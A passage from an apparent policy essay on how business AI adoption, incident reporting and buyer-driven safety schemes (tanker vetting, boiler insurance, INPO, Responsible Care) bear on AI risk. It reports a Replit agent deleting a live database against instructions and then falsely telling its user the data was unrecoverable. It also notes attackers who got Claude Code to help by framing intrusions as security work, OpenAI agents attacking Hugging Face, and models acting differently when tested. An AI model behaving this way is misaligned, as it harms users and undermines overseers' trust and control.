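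Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI use "in producing goods or services" and now asks about use in any business function. In a chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), the share of companies with at least 250 employees that report using AI is about 13% under the old question and reaches 40.7% in October 2026 under the new one. Much of that jump probably comes from the wording.

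Results from other surveys depend heavily on who is asked. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI. Among small businesses in a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% reported using AI but only 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). The safest conclusion is that most businesses do not yet use agents widely, but a substantial minority of large ones do.

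Caution explains only part of the delay. Tinkoff and colleagues found that a fifth of organisations had limited their AI use because of its running costs. Tara Balakrishnan, one of the consultants, says the limit is increasingly how much change an organisation can absorb. The survey also found that the companies profiting most from AI were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most functions, and were also more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions. This group had only 92 respondents, but their answers suggest that a company can adopt AI quickly while still being careful.

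Slow official adoption can also hide uncontrolled use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that employees used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some employees were therefore using AI that their employer had not formally adopted. If a bank's staff paste invoices into a chatbot of their own choosing, the bank's restrictions don't protect it, and it has no log to learn from.

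### Two failures in the field

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes. It still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him he couldn't recover the data. That was false, and he restored the database himself.

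Lemkin described all this publicly as it happened. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically, and to add a mode in which the agent could plan without touching the code. These sensible repairs protected other customers. But Replit builds its agent on models that other companies train. Separate databases limit what an agent can destroy when it ignores instructions, but they don't make the underlying model more likely to follow them. They also make the next failure to follow instructions less visible, since it will probably do no damage.

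The second case was more serious and involved deliberate misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few. The attackers had got the model to help by presenting the attacks as legitimate security work. Anthropic noticed the campaign through its own monitoring, closed the accounts, notified the organisations and improved its classifiers for such attacks.

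Here a developer did learn from use outside the laboratory about a danger that could become catastrophic, but cautious buyers contributed nothing to that. The attackers were the customers, and they would have used the agent however slowly banks adopted theirs. Anthropic also learned of the attack because it could see how people were using its model. Businesses that worry about confidential data often don't want the developer to see this, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have offered some of them arrangements under which the developer doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. This protects a bank's customers, but it also removes records the developer could use to find a fault or an attack.

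### Who hears about a failure

Lemkin's case became widely known because he published it. A bank whose agent nearly paid a fraudster has good reasons not to publish an account, which could worry depositors, draw scrutiny from its regulator and help other fraudsters. If the bank asks the developer for an explanation, a confidentiality clause in their contract may prevent the bank from publishing the answer.

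Public databases can't easily fill the gap. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both draw mainly on news reports, so a draft payment that an employee deleted without telling anyone won't appear in them. Their counts are a poor guide to how often agents fail, and a rise may just mean that journalists have become more interested.

Reporting laws don't cover most of these cases either, since a deleted database would rarely count as a critical safety incident under a law like Illinois's.

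Secrecy does the most damage when many customers have the same problem. If a fault makes an agent ignore its instructions once at each of 100 banks, every bank sees a single odd event and may blame its own settings. Only someone who receives all 100 reports can see the pattern. Banks could report the events to the developer in confidence, and that would often be enough to get the fault fixed. But regulators and rival developers still wouldn't know about it, and the developer has little reason to tell them about an embarrassing pattern. A contract clause that let customers share technical details of failures with an outside body, without naming the bank, would help others learn more from each cautious deployment.

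### Whether the warnings come in time

A warning shot changes behaviour only if four things happen in turn. Somebody must notice the event and trace it to the model instead of to a careless user, the news must reach people with the power to act, those people must see it as a sign of a larger danger, and they must respond before that danger arrives. If each step has a 70% chance of success, independently of the others, only 24% of warnings change behaviour.

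Failures that customers experience are likely to stop at the third or fourth step. Lemkin's was public and had an obvious cause, but the natural response was to fix the database permissions. When an agent ignores an instruction in a small application, that could be an early sign of agents ignoring their overseers in a laboratory, or it could be an ordinary bug. A single case rarely shows which, and the company that sold the agent has a strong incentive to prefer the second explanation.

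Being close to the danger helps people recognize warnings, but not reliably. OpenAI, for example, missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack. If experts who can see the complete records misunderstand a warning, a bank's payments department is unlikely to do better.

The most alarming events of 2026 came from developers' own tests, some of them on models that no customer had. A failure at a bank usually happens later and involves an older model. At the rate Anthropic released models between July and October 2026, a bank that takes a year after a model's release to approve an agent built on it may be nine models behind when the agent makes its first informative mistake.

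For this kind of danger, Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption looks closer to the truth than learning by doing. The warnings came whether or not banks had adopted agents, so the banks that waited didn't deprive anyone of them. But their waiting gained little time where it mattered, because the developers kept using the models themselves. In both economic models, "adoption" covers the whole economy, and a planner who chooses to wait can make everyone wait.

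OpenAI and Anthropic did not cite failures at customer companies as a reason for the main safeguards they added in 2026, though customers' experience may have influenced those decisions. The evidence that such failures improve products is much stronger than the evidence that they change how developers handle catastrophic risk.

A lack of failures among customers can also mislead. In Gans's model, a first period without trouble lowers the estimated chance that AI is harmful, by an amount that depends on how likely the harm was to show itself. Suppose again that this chance starts at 35%. If businesses restrict their agents so tightly that a dangerous tendency would have only a 5% chance of showing, a period without trouble should lower the estimate only to about 34%. A government that sees thousands of agents behave well at banks may conclude that the risk is much lower than that.

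### Whether waiting makes change more abrupt

Some people worry that caution only postpones the shock. If businesses and the public meet each new level of capability soon after it appears, they can adjust their habits, defences and laws gradually. If agents became twice as capable every year, a company that updated its agents annually would deal with one doubling at a time, while one that waited three years would face an eightfold increase at once.

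On the best path in Acemoglu and Lensman's first illustration, adoption stays near zero for two decades, then rises from 3% to 78% of sectors over the next two. They see no problem in that, because by then society is fairly sure that a disaster won't come. But their model leaves out the cost of adjusting quickly, and it assumes that waiting produces knowledge. If businesses wait and nobody studies the technology in the meantime, they get the sudden change without the confidence that was supposed to justify it.

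Cautious buyers could make adoption more sudden by all waiting for the same thing. If several hundred banks hold back until the first audit reports appear in 2028, many may then buy the same well-reviewed agent within a few months. A fault that the auditors missed would affect all of those banks at about the same time, before any of them had enough experience to warn the others.

The worry is weaker for public awareness. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so caution at banks does little to keep AI out of public view. But most people lack experience of agents with real authority. Yotzov and colleagues found that about nine in ten executives had seen no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years, though they expected sizeable effects in the next three. Familiarity with a chatbot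 may do little to prepare people for those effects.

Waiting is more useful if someone uses the time to build defences. Gans suggests investing in computer security, in trustworthy records that can expose forgeries, and in regulators that can react quickly. He also wants public money for alternative AI designs, so that a safer one is available if the dominant design proves harmful. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed. A bank that delays its agent by a year eases that dilemma only if it or someone else uses the year to learn something the government needs to know.

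## Buyer-driven safety rules in other hazardous industries

Older industries offer decades of evidence on whether pressure from customers, insurers or fellow companies can make a dangerous business safer. Oil companies inspect the tankers they hire, insurers inspected steam boilers before agreeing to cover them, American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, and American chemical companies adopted a shared safety code. Only the oil companies are customers in the way that a bank is a customer of an AI developer, but the other three cases help show what has to back customer pressure for it to improve safety.

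### Oil companies and the tankers they hire

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the cleanup and agreed to pay roughly another $1 billion in fines, restitution and civil claims, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. Exxon owned the ship, but an oil company can also lose money and reputation when a tanker it has hired spills its cargo.

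Oil companies check tankers before hiring them, a practice they call vetting. *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers* says they do this to limit their liability and protect their reputation. Oil & Gas Journal's *International Oil Companies to Circulate Tanker Inspection Reports* (1993) says that each major company carried out as many as 3,000 inspections a year. Several companies might inspect the same ship at about the same time because they didn't share their reports.

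In October 1993, 34 oil companies began to share tanker inspection reports through the Ship Inspection Report programme, known as SIRE. An inspector reports on the ship's technical condition and on how its owner manages it. The owner gets a copy and has 14 days to respond. Any participating company considering hiring the tanker can then read the report and the response. SIRE doesn't rate ships or guarantee that they are fit to sail, so each company draws its own conclusion. Chevron (2014) describes a similar inspection programme for offshore vessels, and says that worries about liability determine how each company does its vetting.

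Sharing inspection reports gives the oil companies more influence, even though they decide separately. Suppose a tanker needs repairs that cost $3 million, and each oil company that hires it brings the owner a profit of $500,000. If one company finds the fault and won't hire the tanker, the owner loses less by ignoring the fault than by fixing it. If ten companies read the same report and won't hire it, the owner loses $5 million, so the repair is worth making. Montenegro and Nylund write in their student thesis, *Navigating the Human Factor*, that the tanker industry has seen SIRE as a "ticket to trade".

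It is much harder to tell how many spills SIRE has prevented. Large tanker spills have become far rarer since the 1970s, but the decline began before SIRE started in 1993, and a 1990 US law had already required new tankers to have double hulls. A good study would compare similar ships with and without inspections, but this would be difficult because SIRE's founders hoped to cover 80 to 90% of the world's tankers, and ships outside it probably differ in other ways. OCIMF, the oil companies' forum that runs SIRE, calls it one of its most significant safety initiatives, but that is not a measurement of its effect.

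Inspections also have gaps. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke in two off the French coast while carrying oil for Total, which had vetted the ship. Marine Link's *Group Of 41 Oil Majors To Supply Tanker Status Reports* (2000) explains that SIRE reports deal with operating standards and do not pass or fail a ship's structure. French courts later convicted Total over the pollution because its vetting had been careless.

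SIRE is still voluntary, but governments have used it. Authorities responsible for tanker safety could read the reports from the start. After the *Erika* sank, 41 oil companies offered to give European port inspectors easier access to them. Port inspectors can detain a dangerous ship, which oil companies can only decline to hire.

### Insurers and steam boilers

In the nineteenth century, factory boilers sometimes exploded and killed workers nearby. Insurers paid for much of the damage, so they had a reason to find weak boilers before they exploded. Devanney's blog post *Underwriter Certification of Nuclear* describes their bargain with factory owners, in which a boiler that passed inspection qualified for reasonably priced insurance.

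The inspector could examine the boiler itself and could also fill it with water and raise the pressure above its normal working level. A weak boiler would leak or crack but would not explode as it would with steam inside, because water hardly expands when the pressure drops.

Devanney says that boiler explosions became increasingly rare even though steam pressures and temperatures rose about tenfold. Insurers probably helped, but engineers were also learning to make better steel and stronger joints, and the trend alone doesn't show how much of the decline was due to insurers.

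American insurers had been inspecting boilers since the 1860s and had shown that inspection was practical. But inspection became compulsory in Massachusetts only because of a 1905 explosion that killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, and the state passed detailed boiler rules in 1907. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a national code in 1915, and many states then wrote it into law. These legal requirements closed an important gap, because owners could previously avoid inspection by going without insurance.

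Germany developed a similar system after a boiler exploded at a brewery. Inspection there became a separate business from insurance, and Devanney notes that inspection companies compete for customers. Inspectors that are too strict lose business, which tempts them to be lax and risk missing dangerous boilers. AI auditors whom developers choose and pay would face the same temptation.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

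In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying stricter government rules. Two months later, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Nuclear plant operators, not their electricity customers, created INPO, because they feared that one more bad accident anywhere would threaten them all. Rees's history of the change, *Hostages of Each Other*, is named after this shared danger. Devanney adds a financial reason, which is that under the Price-Anderson Act each operator would have to help pay for a severe accident at another's plant.

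INPO can inspect almost everything that matters. According to the National Commission, as of about 2010 a team of around 20 people examined each site every two years. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from other companies in the industry. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and watched operators deal with simulated emergencies. INPO then gave the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5.

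At a private meeting each year, INPO's president told the chief executives of all 26 operators what grade every site had received. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade there. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Good grades also lowered operators' premiums with their mutual insurer. In 2010 the insurer could look at the ratings but not keep copies. INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) says that members have since authorised INPO to give the insurer copies of the full reports.

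The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), played an important role at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down. INPO then harshly criticised the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, at least three years after the first reports.

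The nuclear industry's performance improved a great deal. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. This measures reliability, which is easier to improve than safety because a reactor that keeps running earns more money. The National Commission also credits the industry with far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. INPO itself reports that radiation exposure and industrial accidents are near record lows, though it acknowledges that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024.

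No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but this proves less than it seems to. Roughly 100 reactors running for 45 years make 4,500 reactor-years. If each reactor had a one in 4,500 chance of melting down every year, the chance of seeing no meltdown in that time would still be

(1 − 1/4,500)^4,500 ≈ 37%

The clean record therefore cannot show that the risk is much lower than that. Nor can it show how much of any reduction came from INPO, since the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. The group also told the NRC not to replace its own engineering inspections with assessments by plant owners, because government inspectors look for faults that might otherwise go unnoticed.

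In nuclear power, the law came first, and private inspection now helps the regulator enforce it. If the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) learns that an operator has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must make sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds out.

### The chemical industry's code

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. The industry's American trade association responded in October 1989 by requiring all its members to adopt a code called Responsible Care. The pressure to do so came mainly from the public and from fear of new regulation, and little of it came from customers.

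The code contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. For example, it required companies to keep reducing waste but set no target amount. Each company assessed itself every year and its chief executive signed the result, with no outside check required. One of the association's own board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but in the programme's first decade it never expelled one for failing to meet the code.

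King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Responsible Care had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. Because the law required every plant above a certain size to report its toxic emissions, King and Lenox could compare members with non-members without relying on the association's figures.

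They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, measured in standard deviations. They then combined each company's plant scores into a single score and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

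Members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year (standard error 0.014). A lasting difference between the two groups could explain this, so King and Lenox also compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left. The effect was still negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This comparison is much weaker because it relies only on companies that changed their membership during the study. The results show no visible benefit from membership, but they don't establish that it made companies dirtier.

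The analysis also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1990, non-members' yearly improvement in emissions rose by 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to non-members, which then had to improve. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join, perhaps because membership protected them from criticism. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

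Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look worse, and emissions are not the same as accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that Responsible Care improved members' accident record. Because safer companies might have been more likely to join, they used pressure from regulators over pollution, which they assumed made companies join without directly affecting accidents. This method fails if the same pressure also made managers run their plants more safely, which is possible.

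Both results can be right. An explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from ordinary pollution falls on other people. A company that learned better practices through Responsible Care therefore had more reason to use them against accidents than against pollution. In a presentation on the same research, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year.

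Responsible Care also seems to have protected members' reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one company's accident did less harm to others in the industry after the programme began. That gave companies a reason to keep the programme whether or not it reduced pollution.

The industry still describes the programme as a success. The American Chemistry Council, as the trade association is now called, says that its members' employee safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. Large companies may be safer for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't show that Responsible Care caused the difference. Injury rates also mostly count ordinary workplace accidents, so they are a poor guide to the chance of another Bhopal.

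Responsible Care did become stricter. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates compulsory independent certification to 2005. But Congress had ordered new rules on chemical accidents in 1990, a year after the programme began, without waiting to see whether the code worked.

### Five conditions for outside pressure

The successful cases suggest five conditions for buyer-driven safety rules to work. Those who set the rules share the loss, are few or work together, can inspect the hazard, and can drop a company that refuses to improve. The fifth condition is that a regulator can act when they can't.

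| Condition | Tankers | Boilers | Nuclear plants | Early Responsible Care | Business use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | For accidents more than pollution | For ordinary mistakes |
| Few or coordinated | 34 companies at the start | Specialist insurers | 26 operators in 2010 | One trade association | Thousands of separate customers |
| Hazard open to inspection | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No outside inspection required | Rarely |
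| Refusal has consequences | No charter | No insurance | Higher premiums or shutdown | Expulsion, in theory | Lost sales |
| Regulator behind the rule | Yes | Later | Yes | Yes, but not for the code itself | In a few places |

Oil companies vet ships in large part because they share the losses from an accident. Total's conviction showed that a customer could be punished for vetting a ship badly. A bank that buys AI from a developer has no similar reason to worry about safety inside the developer's laboratory. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody would have thought to sue OpenAI's customers for choosing a careless supplier.

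AI customers are also far more scattered than oil companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to many of these customers through their cloud marketplaces and could demand inspections much as the oil companies did, but they also invest in AI developers or compete with them. Banks could instead pool reports on AI developers and each decide what to buy. An agreement to boycott a developer might break competition law, which King and Lenox say also limits how trade associations can punish their members. Building such a system takes time. SIRE got a uniform report only in 1997 and a scheme for accrediting inspectors in 2000, according to an OCIMF history.

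The biggest difference is in what the inspector can see. A tanker inspector boards the ship that may spill its cargo. A bank's auditor can examine the invoice agent, its login and its log, but not the developer's training runs or the unreleased models that the developer's researchers use. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have access much closer to the tanker inspector's.

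Even with full access, AI inspectors have no equivalent of the water-pressure test for boilers, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Inspectors can also board a ship and miss the defect that later sinks it, as happened with the *Erika*.

Competition and trade secrets would also make it risky for AI developers to let rivals inspect their laboratories. The National Commission noted a similar worry about oil companies inspecting one another's drilling technology. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists several advantages that the nuclear industry had: a single transformative accident, little competition between regional utilities, essentially identical technology and no trade secrets to protect. A nuclear operator could therefore safely show a visitor from another utility how its control room worked.

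Dropping a supplier also reduces risk less in AI than in shipping. A tanker that no oil company hires has no cargo to spill, but an AI developer that loses every bank as a customer can still run its most capable model in-house for as long as its money lasts. Even for tankers the remedy is incomplete, because a rejected ship can find less careful customers. Many old tankers in the so-called shadow fleet, for example, carry sanctioned oil.

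A regulator matters most when customers' own interests don't protect others. BP hired the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig from another company and had its own staff aboard, so it could inspect the work. It also had a great deal to lose, as the 2010 well blowout cost it tens of billions of dollars. But federal rules set no meaningful requirements for cementing the well, and regulators relied on standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbied for the industry. Industry officials told the National Commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2009, offshore oil workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places.

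In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly concludes from his research that effective self-regulation programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and that more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could order the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut, while the state laws on frontier AI rely mainly on small fines. The US government's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 concerned access by foreign users, not the company's own research.

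### The problem of choosing successful cases

These histories could mislead because people tend to write less about voluntary schemes that failed, which may have disappeared or been replaced by a law. Someone who looks only at the SIRE, boiler and INPO programmes would then overestimate the chance that a new scheme will succeed.

Failures are also easy to find. The National Commission describes a programme that let America's largest investment banks assess their own risks from 2004. The regulator ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities had a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the government refrained from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. But the commission chose both examples to argue for stronger government oversight, so they are not a fair sample either.

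Timing creates a further bias. Nash finds that trade associations' environmental codes appear in industries that the public sees as unsafe or unable to control themselves. These industries usually face pressure from governments and the press at the same time, so some improvement would probably come without the code. Many programmes also begin just after a disaster, when performance is unusually poor. The 60% figure for American reactors comes from the year after Three Mile Island, when the industry was in crisis, so part of the later rise was probably recovery.

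Four industries are also too few to show which conditions are necessary. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and these industries cover at most four of those combinations. Tankers and nuclear plants meet nearly all five conditions, so their histories can't show whether three or four would have been enough.

Responsible Care is the only one of the four cases with studies that compare members with non-members, and its results are mixed. SIRE and INPO might also look less impressive if researchers had measured them in the same way. For AI, researchers could decide in advance what to count, such as escapes from test environments, and compare developers before and after large customers start asking for evaluators' reports. The answer would be uncertain because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and customers would first have to persuade them to disclose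 the incidents.
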